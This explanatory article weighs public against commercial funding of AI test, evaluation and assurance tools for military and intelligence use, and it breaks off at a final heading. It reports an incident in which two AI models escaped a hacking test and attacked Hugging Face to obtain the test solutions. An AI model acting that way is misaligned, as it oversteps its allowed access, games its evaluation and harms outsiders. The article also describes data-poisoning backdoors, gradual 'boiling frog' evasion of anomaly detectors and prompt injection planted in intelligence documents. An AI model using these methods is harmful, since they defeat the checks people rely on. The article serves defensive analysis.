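# Public funding of tools for reliable AI in national security

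## What it means to show that a military AI system is reliable

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and the operators of power grids and other critical systems now use software that engineers train on data instead of writing rule by rule. Before these organisations depend on it, they need evidence that it works, that an enemy cannot easily break it, and that its users can understand its output. Reliability tools are the methods, software, data and test facilities that produce this evidence. The usual official term for this work is test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). People disagree about whether governments should pay for more of these tools, leave the work to commercial developers, make independent testing compulsory, or keep AI out of tasks where nobody can show that it works.

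A hypothetical surveillance drone can illustrate the vocabulary. The small drone carries a camera and an image model, a program that draws a box around every vehicle in view and labels it, for example, as a "tank", "truck" or "ambulance". An analyst on the ground watches the boxes and decides what to report. Engineers trained the model on 200,000 labelled photographs, nearly all from one desert range in summer.

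Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, while validation means checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Suppose a contract requires a drone's vehicle-detection model to find at least 90 per cent of vehicles by day from a height of 500 metres. In testing, the model finds 930 of 1,000 vehicles, which suggests a true rate between about 91 and 95 per cent, so it passes verification. It may well fail validation, because the contract does not require it to label the vehicles correctly, and a model that mistakes one in three ambulances for army trucks would still meet the specification.

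An accurate model can also produce mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose the analyst is looking for 20 missile launchers among 10,000 vehicles, with a model that recognises 90 per cent of launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for launchers. It will flag 18 real launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so roughly 85 per cent of its alarms will be false. Whether that is acceptable depends on the analyst's job and can't be judged from an accuracy score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the two checks in the same way. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a task group that will provide tools for judging whether AI systems meet design requirements and whether they suffice for their intended uses.

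When the drone moves north in winter, snow covers the ground and the trucks carry white nets. Distribution shift is a difference like this between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to apply AI to drone footage, showed that models need retraining when operating conditions change, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force.

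Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working when someone is deliberately trying to make it fail, for instance by painting a pattern on a tank's roof that makes the model label it a bus. An enemy can also interfere before the model is trained. For example, someone at the firm that labels the photographs could add a small yellow square to a few hundred pictures of tanks and label them all "civilian car". The finished model then has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Ordinary tests don't reveal it because the testers have no reason to show the model a tank with a yellow square. Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, writing from inside US defence and intelligence organisations, complained in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020) that most defensive research looked only at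 the model itself, although an attacker can also strike at data collection, training or deployment.

When the model labels a truck as a tank, the analyst wants to know why. Explainability is the degree to which a person can get a usable account of why a system produced an output. The drone's display might include a heat map colouring the parts of the image that most influenced the label. If the colour sits on the tracks in the sand behind the truck, the analyst has good reason to doubt the label. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, for example by finding the units that respond to tracks in sand. It is one route to explainability, and showing the analyst the most similar training photographs would be another.

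People deciding whether to use a system can organize this evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use. For the drone, the top claim might be that analysts may use the labels to decide where to look again, over open desert by day. The case would not cover the winter deployment. The top claim would rest on smaller ones: the model finds enough vehicles, the photographs have a known origin, and analysts notice when the labels are wrong. Each would be listed with the test result or record that supports it, so a reader who rejects one piece of evidence can see which claims lose support.

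A commander should end up with justified confidence, meaning trust that matches the evidence. The phrase comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, an international standard for systems assurance that the US National Security Commission on AI took up in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*. Under that standard, the more heavily people depend on a system, the stronger the grounds they need for confidence in it, so evidence good enough for pointing a camera is not good enough for aiming a missile. An analyst can also trust a system too much, accepting every label it produces, or too little, ignoring good labels for a month after one morning of errors.

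### Where ordinary software testing runs out

The program in a conventional altimeter is a useful contrast to the drone. Engineers specify what the program must do, and testers feed it chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. When an output is wrong, someone finds the faulty line of code. Because the testers can read the formula in the code, they can check it at sea level and at 10,000 metres and trust most of the results in between.

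Nobody can write an equally complete specification for "ambulance seen from above". Engineers supply examples because they cannot write the full rule, so testers have no such rule to check against. The National Academies committee considered it a fundamental and persistent challenge to know what requirements to test against.

The model's behaviour also comes from its data. If nearly every tank in the training photographs stands on sand, the model may treat sand as a sign of tanks. Reviewing the code would not reveal this mistake, so testers have to find out who took the photographs, who labelled them and what is missing from the set.

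Updating a model makes its earlier test results out of date. Suppose a model performs poorly in snow, so engineers add 5,000 winter photographs to its training data and retrain it. Retraining adjusts millions of numbers at once, so the new version may do better on snow and worse on sand. Air forces traditionally separate developmental testing, which happens during design, from operational testing, in which ordinary crews use the finished system in realistic conditions. The committee found no clear line between the two for AI. It wanted testing to continue for as long as the system is in service, with instruments on board to log how performance changes.

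Finally, small changes in the input can change the output. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^24,082 forms, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Testers could assume that the altimeter behaved predictably between the values they checked, but an alteration too faint for a person to notice can make an image model label a truck as a bus. NSCAI described such systems as brittle at the edges of their competence and added that it is hard to anticipate where those edges lie.

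The Academies' committee thought that the systems engineering principles behind 75 years of Air Force testing apply equally well to AI, and proposed building on them.

### What military and critical use adds

An average score can be enough for a commercial photo app, but the drone's enemy will look for the one paint scheme that the model misses and put it on all his vehicles. A 93 per cent success rate in last year's trials may then be a poor guide to how the drone will perform. Shipp and colleagues raised the same difficulty for computer networks, and saw a need to understand when a percentage is the right measure of risk and when a single rare catastrophe matters more.

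Shipp and colleagues' best example is the anomaly detector, a kind of software that guards critical systems. It learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic departs from it. If the detector keeps learning from live traffic, an intruder can change the traffic slightly each day, never by enough to trigger the alarm, until the attack looks normal. Security researchers call this a "boiling frog" attack. Shipp and colleagues also reported that most defences that did well on images and spam had limited success in defending networks, so a tool that protects a drone may do little for a power company.

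Military data are often scarce. Suppose an adversary unveils a new launcher, and the air force has 40 photographs of it for testing. The model gets all 40 right. Even if the 40 were a fair sample, that result would only rule out an error rate above about 7 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. More photographs may exist in another agency's classified files, where neither the contractor nor a university laboratory can use them.

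Mistakes can kill people in an ambulance or soldiers surprised by a tank the system missed, and a named person is accountable for them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security places responsibility on commanders, directors and agency heads. To meet that responsibility, a commander needs evidence she can read, not just a vendor's assurance that the model is good.

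Unreliable communications make it even harder to show that a model is reliable. The drone may lose its link over contested ground, so the model has to run on a small onboard computer while nobody can watch for failures or send a fix. The analyst may receive only the model's labels, without the video. Monitoring equipment helps, but an enemy can tap or tamper with it.

Most certification rules were developed for conventional software. Aviation standards call for engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but there is no obvious way to do this with a trained model. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, sets further testing requirements.

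### An agent that summarises intelligence

The same terms apply to a very different hypothetical system. An intelligence agency gives access to 400 overnight reports to a language-model agent, a program that uses a large language model to choose and carry out a series of steps. The agent searches the reports, opens the ones that look relevant and writes a one-page summary for a senior officer.

Verification is easy but limited. A script can check that the summary fits on a page and that every sentence cites a real report. Validation is much harder than for the drone, because there is no correct summary to compare with. The worst failure may be an omission, and the officer cannot see what the agent left out. An experiment could test whether officers who read the summary reach the same judgements as colleagues who read all 400 reports, but it would require many people whose time is expensive.

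The attacks also change. An opponent who expects the agency to collect a certain document can plant an instruction in it for the agent to play down troop movements. Every new crisis causes distribution shift. As for explainability, the agent will write a paragraph on why it chose these reports, which may have little to do with the computation that produced the choice. The agency probably rents the model from a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, so it may never see the training data or control when the model changes.

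NIST has a group working on this problem. According to ExecutiveGov, the group will work with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and security weaknesses in language models intended for intelligence analysis.

### Four things a state can pay for

"Funding reliability" can mean quite different purchases:

- Basic research, which yields knowledge, such as why faint changes to an image mislead a model. In the United States the National Science Foundation pays for much work of this sort.
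- Tools, which turn that knowledge into something a tester can run: a program that searches a model for backdoors, say, or one that generates thousands of snowy scenes for the drone.
- Shared test facilities and data, which no single project would build for itself. The National Academies committee welcomed a proving ground for autonomy and AI that opened at Eglin Air Force Base in 2022. A common library of labelled winter footage would belong here too.
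- Staff who test: people who know both AI and military operations, and whose job is to find out whether the drone works.

Funding research, tools or staff alone does not make up for a lack of the others. A backdoor scanner is no use to a test wing where nobody can run it, and a hundred new testers will achieve little if nobody knows how to measure what they are looking for. Informed observers have identified different shortages. Shipp and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers had not sufficiently investigated how to evaluate the security of AI models, which is a gap in research. In 2023 the Academies' committee found that the Air Force had no service-wide cadre of AI experts and tested its AI by ad hoc methods, which suggests gaps in staffing and organisation.

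### The official bodies and their names

Most of the well-documented programmes are American. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the Pentagon and has run several programmes on robust and explainable AI. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) promotes the use of data and AI across the armed forces. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads the Pentagon's independent test office, which oversees realistic trials of major systems and reports to Congress and the department's secretary. Their parent department has used the name Department of War since September 2025; it appears in earlier documents as the Department of Defense.

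CAISSI is the AI testing and standards centre at NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Its duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and examine adversaries' systems for backdoors. They do not include testing the drone. The closest British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models and studies their risks. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the institute's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

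The American centre has had three names. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described that change as a turn away from "safety". The present name, with its extra S, was in use by 12 October 2026, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move. The centre's duties barely changed with the latest name. NIST's list of them closely follows the Commerce Department's earlier statement on CAISI, but replaces "AI" with "SI".

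That substitution follows from President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which told executive agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the order covers websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change the wording of statutes or require agencies to revise older regulations or contracts, so both sets of terms will stay in use for years.

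The order, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*, gives "SI" the meaning that American law already gave to "artificial intelligence", so even the modest image model on the drone counts as super intelligence. This usage is easy to misread because researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine that surpasses people in every intellectual domain. The National Science Foundation's *Super Intelligence* describes the agency as a major funder of "SI research", meaning AI research. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on which CAISSI requested comments in November 2026, is about the extra ability that people gain from ordinary AI systems.

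## The case for public funding: why markets supply too few reliability tools

A company will build a backdoor scanner or a library of winter footage only if it expects to earn back the cost. Advocates of public funding argue that it often can't, even when the tool is worth far more than it costs. Economists call the result underprovision, meaning that the market supplies less of a good than its benefit to society warrants.

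Suppose a tool for testing image models in bad weather costs $12 million to develop and would save eight agencies $3 million each, or $24 million in total. If its maker can collect from only three of them, it can earn at most $9 million. Nobody builds the tool, and the public loses a net gain of $12 million. Much of the case for public funding consists of reasons why a maker cannot collect what its tool is worth.

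### Knowledge that others can copy

The other five agencies may be able to use the maker's discovery without buying anything. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force, made this argument about basic research in 1959. A firm that studies why models fail in snow may produce findings that help carmakers, drone builders and rival laboratories, but it can't charge most of them. It therefore spends less on research than would be best for society. Nelson also saw that the obvious remedy, letting firms restrict access to their findings and charge for it, does harm because science moves fastest when findings circulate freely.

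Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, traced the problem to the nature of information. A buyer cannot know what information is worth until she has it, and then she no longer needs to pay for it. If she does pay, she can copy it and pass it on at almost no cost. Engineers also take what they know with them when they change employers.

Patents help less than one might expect, because no workable patent law could keep track of everyone who benefits from a discovery. Arrow imagined elaborate tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that property ought to pay for the discovery, and so should any inventor whom the result prompts to examine similar metals and anyone who benefits from what that inventor finds.

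Even if patents worked perfectly, they would cause a different loss. Letting another agency use a finished test method costs almost nothing, so any price that stops the agency from using it wastes some of the method's value. Arrow concluded that private firms do too little research, and that the better they become at charging for the results, the less others use those results.

He also expected firms to avoid risky research because nobody will insure it. A policy that paid out on failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Large corporations can spread the risk over many small projects, so this part of the argument is weaker for today's frontier developers than for a start-up.

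Arrow's mathematics also suggested a bias against big improvements. If testers spend $100 on each trial and an inventor finds a way to do it for $90, he can charge a licence fee of just under $10 and keep almost the whole saving. If his method costs only $10, he may earn most by charging a $50 fee, because testers will then run many more trials. The testers keep $40 of the saving on each trial, so the inventor collects only part of what his invention is worth.

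Arrow thought the shortfall would be worst in basic research, whose only use is in further research. Applied results also benefit competitors. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes product and process improvements that spill over to them. But a firm needs its own researchers to understand a rival's results, which gives it some reason to do research even if rivals can use its findings.

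Basic research is also hard to identify in computer science. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, admitted that he had once believed basic researchers paid little attention to practical uses. The history of the transistor changed his mind. A team at Bell Laboratories built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and the puzzle led to new physics. Interpretability research looks similar. Researchers ask deep questions about how models compute, and a developer with a malfunctioning product has an immediate interest in the answers.

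### Public goods and Samuelson's condition

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson defined shared goods more generally, as goods that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*). Economists now usually add a second condition, that nobody can exclude people who don't pay. National defence is the textbook example of a public good, and a published test method also qualifies. Economists would call test software with a licence key a club good, because the vendor can refuse to issue the key.

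Samuelson also worked out how much of a public good a society should buy. With bread, each person buys until another loaf is worth only its price to him. Everyone benefits from the same unit of a public good, so their benefits add up. Supply should grow until the sum of the marginal benefits, meaning what each user gains from one more unit, equals the marginal cost of that unit. For the eight agencies:

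MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MB₈ = MC

Suppose the weather tool exists and its maker can add new terrains for $1 million each. Jungle would save each of the eight agencies $300,000, or $2.4 million in all, and mountains would save each $150,000, or $1.2 million in all, so both are worth adding. Coast would save each agency only $100,000, or $800,000 in all, which is less than the cost, so the maker should stop after mountains. But a company that can collect from only three agencies would get at most $900,000 for jungle, so it would not add any of these terrains.

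The agencies could agree to share the cost, but each has a reason not to contribute. In the Stanford entry's example, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Each is better off not paying, whatever the other does, so they get no station. In *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure*, Samuelson wrote that his proof showed the "fatal inability of any decentralized market or voting mechanism" to reach the best level of supply.

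Real people are less selfish than Bob and Sally. Experimenters have often given students a small sum, such as ten euros, and let them choose how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter then doubles and divides equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contributions typically total 40 to 60 per cent of the amount that would be best for the group, and they fall when the group plays again. This shortfall supports the case for public funding, although students in an experiment are a poor model of government departments.

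Unlike Bob and Sally, the eight agencies share a treasury if they belong to one government, and the legislature can buy the tool for all of them. If it doesn't, that is a failure of public budgeting as much as of the market.

### When commercial customers are enough

If five commercial customers, perhaps carmakers and insurers, would also pay $2 million each for the weather tool, the maker would earn $19 million on a $12 million investment and need no subsidy, even though five agencies still paid nothing. Two such customers would be enough. The economist Lynne Kiesling (2006) argued more generally, against a common reading of Samuelson, that someone who can gain enough from a good to cover its cost will provide it, whether or not others benefit for free.

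A maker can also fund a product it has to give away by linking it to one it can sell. British shipowners often paid for lighthouses through dues at the ports, since no lighthouse keeper could charge passing ships for the light. Similarly, an AI company could publish its test method and sell the computing time needed to run the tests.

Kiesling's point shows that somebody will build the tool, but not how good it will be. Carmakers and insurers have no use for jungle terrain. The maker can still collect only $900,000 for it, although it is worth $2.4 million to the agencies, so the maker leaves it out. A subsidy of a little over $100,000 would persuade the maker to include it. A government that instead paid the full $12 million would spend nearly all of it on something the market would have supplied anyway.

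The argument for public funding therefore applies to only some tools. Before subsidising a tool, an official would need to know who else would buy it, what they would pay, and which features only the state wants.

### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Good products can also fail to sell because customers can't tell them from bad ones. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars as its main example. The seller knows whether his car is a lemon (a bad car), but the buyer doesn't, so she offers what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer less. In the extreme case, the market collapses.

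The same thing could happen to an agency buying image models. Suppose it would pay $10 million for a reliable model and $4 million for an unreliable one. A reliable model costs its vendor $8 million to make, an unreliable one costs $3 million, and half the vendors offer each kind. Because the agency can't tell them apart, it offers the average of what it would pay for each, $7 million. Vendors of reliable models can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave. The agency realises this and cuts its offer to $4 million. It ends up with an unreliable model, although it and a vendor of a reliable one would both have gained from a deal at $9 million.

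Test tools are worth having because a trustworthy test would let buyers tell reliable models from unreliable ones. It is less clear that the state must pay for them. A vendor with a reliable model would gladly pay to prove it, and once a few vendors have done so, buyers will wonder about the rest. Akerlof also discussed private remedies such as guarantees and brand names. But a guarantee is worth little if the system first fails in a war. And an agency that can't judge a model may be no better at judging the tool that tests it, so bad tools can fill the market for test tools too. Akerlof's argument supports public standards and independent testers more directly than it supports research grants.

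### Harm to third parties

Some people who benefit from reliable AI neither buy nor sell it. If a drone labels an ambulance as a truck, the patients inside may be at risk, even though they had no part in the contract for the drone. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities.

Companies spend less on reliability when some of the damage from a failure would fall on others, even if a good tool is already on sale. Suppose a developer can buy containment software for $5 million that would prevent $12 million of expected damage. If $3 million of that damage would fall on the developer and $9 million on strangers, the developer won't buy it. A subsidy could change the decision, but so could a law that made the developer pay for the strangers' losses.

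*Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, by Aaron Dorshow, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, bases its case for research funding on an incident of this kind. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped from a closed test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to obtain the test solutions. Hugging Face had no part in the test, so the incident is a good example of harm to an outsider. It is weaker evidence that more research is needed, because a single breach can't show whether new science or more careful use of existing safeguards would have prevented it.

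### One buyer with secret needs

For some tools, the government is the only possible customer. A bank has no use for a test that shows whether a model recognises an enemy's new launcher. A company may need security clearances just to learn the requirement, and it can't show the results to other customers. The agency may want only one copy. Once the company has paid to develop the tool, the agency can push for a low price because the company can't sell it to anyone else. Investors who foresee this will invest elsewhere.

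DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide to a research programme for universities, lists needs that set national security apart. Systems may have to act faster than people can supervise them, connect securely to old equipment and meet strict certification standards. Commercial customers share some of these needs, so secrecy and small orders limit supply mainly for the needs they don't share.

Arrow described one way to handle the risk. When the cost of a military item is very uncertain, the government often pays whatever the work costs plus a fixed fee. This shifts the risk to the state, which can bear it better than a contractor can, so more firms are willing to take on the work.

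A lone buyer, however, doesn't have Bob and Sally's problem, because it receives the whole benefit and so has every reason to pay. If the launcher test is worth $20 million to the air force and costs $12 million, the air force can order it. Secrecy and small orders are therefore reasons for the government to be a dependable customer, with a budget and a long contract, but much weaker reasons for it to subsidize AI companies in general.

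### Four kinds of tool

*Explainability.* Rivals can adopt interpretability methods as soon as researchers publish them. One method may work on many models, so its total benefit can be large. Buyers also have trouble judging quality. DARPA warns that automated explanations may be fluent but unfaithful, and an analyst may well prefer the vendor whose heat map looks most convincing. Outsiders can suffer when an analyst believes a false explanation, though the link is indirect. Secrecy affects the analyst's display more than the underlying method. The case for public funding is weaker where developers can use interpretability to repair their own products, or where lenders must explain loan refusals, since both have reasons to pay for it themselves.

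The economic case for public funding is weakest for verification tools. When the specification is in writing, a buyer can usually check whether a product meets it, and the company whose product passes collects most of the benefit. Makers of chips and aircraft already pay for verification tools. Secrecy need not be an obstacle, because a vendor can sell a general tool and let the agency enter its own requirements. The case is stronger for basic research on proofs for trained models, which others can copy, and for checks against faults that would mainly hurt third parties.

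*Validation.* The single-buyer argument is strong here, because testing a drone over a contested coast in winter takes footage and crews that no commercial customer wants. Akerlof's argument also applies, since a vendor usually knows better than the agency where its training data are thin. Civilians bear part of the harm when a flawed system passes validation. Copying is barely a problem, because classified footage does not spread to competitors the way a published method does. Only agencies cleared to see the footage can share it, and the agency that needs it most can often justify buying it alone.

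*Security.* The argument from third-party harm is strongest here, since an attacker who takes over one organisation's model may use it to reach others. Buyers can't easily tell whether a scanner has missed a backdoor. A published defence helps everyone who adopts it, but it also shows attackers what they must get around. Commercial demand is large because ordinary criminals cost companies money. It is smaller for defences against hostile states, where the government's special needs matter more.

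### What advocates ask for

The National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body that Congress set up, made the best-known early appeal for public funding in its 2021 final report. The commission argued mainly from the government's needs as a user. It reasoned that if AI systems kept failing unpredictably, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would not fund them. It also said that existing tests could not give enough assurance and that agencies had no common measures of trustworthiness.

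The commission wanted more federal research on AI security, robustness and interpretability, and on how to test AI. It asked the Pentagon to make test tools available across the department and to update its physical and simulated test ranges. It wanted NIST to supply standards, measures and tools and to update them regularly. It also proposed a long-term research effort on how people and AI systems work together. These recommendations can be sound even if markets work well, since a government has to pay for what it needs.

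*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, relies more on market failure. Its most useful contribution is to separate reliability work by how likely companies are to pay for it. Companies will fix failures that lose them customers or expose them to lawsuits, such as a rude chatbot or a self-driving car that crashes. They are less likely to pay for costly basic research into what models can do, years of work on protecting AI infrastructure from hostile states, or the study of accidents that arise when many AI agents interact, where nobody may know whom to hold liable.

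Kraprayoon proposed a consortium of government, companies and universities, led jointly by DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Companies would contribute models and computing time and keep the commercial rights to the results, which the government could use freely for its own purposes. Fast grants and prizes would support early work, and a fellowship for young researchers and grant managers would cost about $40 million a year. For a smaller start, agencies could move 5 to 10 per cent of their existing AI research money to security and assurance.

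The memo also proposes advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product at a set price if someone makes it. This approach fits the weather tool well. If the government promised $1.6 million for each of the eight agencies, the maker would receive $12.8 million, enough to cover its costs. Each agency would still gain $1.4 million, and the public would pay nothing if the tool never appeared. Kraprayoon would use such commitments where the government can define clear technical milestones.

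One of the memo's arguments also counts against its own premise. Kraprayoon says companies would join the consortium because they need security solutions to win business customers and enter regulated industries. If so, they have a commercial reason to pay for at least some of the work, and the case for public money is stronger for defences against hostile states than for security features that a hospital or bank would demand anyway.

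Americans for Responsible Innovation emphasizes competition more. It argues that AI companies are under such pressure to build the next model that they neglect assurance, and that the research is exceptionally hard even for companies that try. But the research would be hard for governments too, and difficulty justifies a subsidy only if it makes the work too risky or too slow to pay off for a private investor.

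The group asks Congress to create and adequately fund programmes for assurance research, and to pass the Reliable AI Research Act. As one precedent, it cites spending by the National Institutes of Health, which it argues increased the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. But patents cover discoveries that somebody can own, and the worry is that companies will invest too little in reliability because they can't own enough of the result. The group's other precedent, the Human Genome Project, is a closer match because public money produced data for others to build on.

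The US government had accepted much of this reasoning by 2026. AI Forge is based on the premise that private industry underfunds problems specific to national security because they lack immediate commercial payoff. DARPA drew the research challenges partly from a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier developers and AI chiefs from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The participants know the field well, but both the companies and the agencies stand to benefit from public research money, so their agreement is not independent proof.

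DARPA also hopes that early public work will make the problems less risky and so draw companies in. This can work if risk is deterring them, because the state can fund a project until it looks promising and leave the rest to industry. But if companies stay out because they could never charge for the results, technical success will not bring them in, and the state will have to keep paying.

### Would public spending correct the shortage?

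Showing that markets supply too few reliability tools does not prove that a government would do better. Arrow favoured public finance for research, but he saw that an agency must still decide how much to spend and how to get researchers to use the money well. He doubted that anyone could calculate the right amount, and hoped at most that officials would estimate the returns on past research and adjust their spending accordingly.

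Charles Hitch of RAND, in a comment printed with Arrow's paper, showed what can go wrong when the state carries the risk. Before the Second World War, companies that wanted to sell a new combat aircraft to the Army Air Corps built prototypes with their own money. The Air Corps flew the prototypes and gave the winner a production contract. Later, when a new aircraft or missile could cost $0.5 billion to $2 billion to develop, the Air Force usually had to choose from drawings. Companies promised too much, the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic proposals, and competition ended once it had picked a winner. A ministry that funds test tools based on written proposals faces the same temptation to favour the most optimistic ones.

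Public money might also replace private money. Most studies reviewed in the Stanford entry find little or no such effect, and in work on American public radio, each dollar of government support reduced private contributions by 12 to 19 cents. Listeners' donations are very different from corporate research budgets, though. If only a few hundred people can do the work, a new grant programme may mostly draw them away from companies or raise their pay.

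Nelson came to think that the market failure argument was incomplete. Universities and public laboratories have their own reasons for doing research and their own strengths, which he thought market failure alone could not explain. The HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, quotes him as later calling market failure a "disastrous way to think about the role of the state". He still supported open science, and in his 2006 essay he still thought that patents on basic findings let their owners keep competing researchers out. For reliability tools, this favours public support for work that anyone may use over stronger ownership rights for companies.

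The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing research, gives weight to the theoretical objections but finds that the evidence still supports the general presumption that markets underinvest in research. It also emphasises that open research guides and complements companies' own work. These findings are a good reason to expect some public research on reliability to be worthwhile, but they don't show which tool an official should fund.

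Taxes also impose a cost when they distort people's choices. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, points out that the simple rule of adding up benefits assumes they do not. If raising each dollar costs the economy $1.30, the $12 million weather tool costs $15.6 million. It is still worth funding if all eight agencies save $3 million each, for a total of $24 million. If only five use it, they save $15 million, and the public loses $0.6 million.

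## The case for relying on commercial developers

Supporters of relying on commercial developers can accept that a company rarely collects the full value of a test tool. But they argue that companies selling AI to thousands of customers have to make it reliable anyway, and that officials would do a poor job of filling the remaining gap. They think the state should be a demanding customer that buys commercial AI, leaves most reliability work to the makers, and pays separately only for what nobody else wants.

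### Customers who already pay

A bank loses money when a model misreads a contract, and patients may sue a hospital whose model invents a drug dose. Both the bank and the hospital would pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes, and enough such customers can cover the cost of developing it without a subsidy. An intelligence agency that uses the same model to summarise overnight reports benefits too.

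Some businesses also seem willing to pay for evidence that AI is reliable. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new service from AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The service combines an audit of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in promoting this market. The launch shows that the providers expect customers, but it doesn't show how many businesses will buy the service.

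The state gains more from commercial developers the more its needs overlap with those of banks and hospitals. All of them benefit from protection against instructions hidden in documents, but no bank will pay for a model that can tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* describes an experiment by Vals, a private evaluator whose customers include parts of the US government. Vals gave models from eight companies hypothetical targeting cases, and many of the models regularly mistook civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers for military targets. The cases were simulations and the companies' rules forbid such uses, so the results don't show how often the models would err in real operations. They suggest that a model good enough to sell to offices may still be bad at identifying military targets.

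### What developers know

A developer can change a model's training, while an outside tester can often do little more than send it questions. The developer also records far more failures. Suppose a fault appears once in a million questions. A tester who asks 10,000 questions has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. A developer whose customers ask 100 million questions a day will log about 100 examples daily, although its staff still have to notice them.

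Governments also struggle to hire people who could do this work. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing the US military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. These vacancies are indirect evidence at best, because the office is not a research laboratory. They also complicate the case for relying on commercial developers, because a department without experts can't easily judge developers' claims.

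The developer's advantage shrinks on a classified network. If the agency keeps its logs secret, the developer may never see the 100 examples. Intelligence analysts also ask different questions from office workers, so a fault that is rare among bank customers could be common among analysts.

The pace of model releases is another reason to leave the work to developers. If they replace their models every four months, a three-year research programme will span nine generations, and its findings about the first may be useless by the end. This is a good argument against funding research on one model's quirks, but a poor one against funding a library of winter footage, which testers could use on all nine.

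### Officials who choose badly

A company that builds the wrong test tool loses its own money and stops when nobody buys it. When an official funds the wrong tool, taxpayers bear the loss, and she has no sales figures from which to spot the mistake. The programme may also continue because its staff and contractors want it to.

Hitch's example of the US Air Force choosing aircraft from drawings supports this argument. A commercial model is more like one of the earlier prototypes than a drawing, because the buyer can try it before signing a large contract.

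But an official who buys commercial AI can still choose a model badly. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reported that the Pentagon's November 2026 guidance on buying "unbiased" AI contained broad language that officials could apply unevenly and that could deter smaller contractors from competing. Government failure is therefore a reason to prefer purchases that officials can easily reverse, whether they are buying research or finished products.

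### The cost of waiting

Armed forces can lose lives by fielding a useful system late. Suppose a drone's labels would save two soldiers a month, and further tests would take six months. Waiting costs 12 lives. If the tests have a 20 per cent chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise kill 40 people, they save eight lives on average, so the commander should use the drone now. If the chance is 40 per cent, they save 16, so she should wait. Testing is worth the delay when

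p × L > b × T

where p is the chance that the tests reveal a serious flaw, L is the loss that finding it would prevent, b is the monthly benefit of using the system, and T is the delay in months.

Advocates of speed believe that b is large, particularly if an adversary is adopting AI quickly. They can also argue that soldiers will find flaws by using the system. That works well for a program that drafts emails, since L is small and somebody will spot a bad email, but much worse for a program that selects targets. Nobody knows p before testing, so a commander who skips the tests is relying on a guess.

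### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

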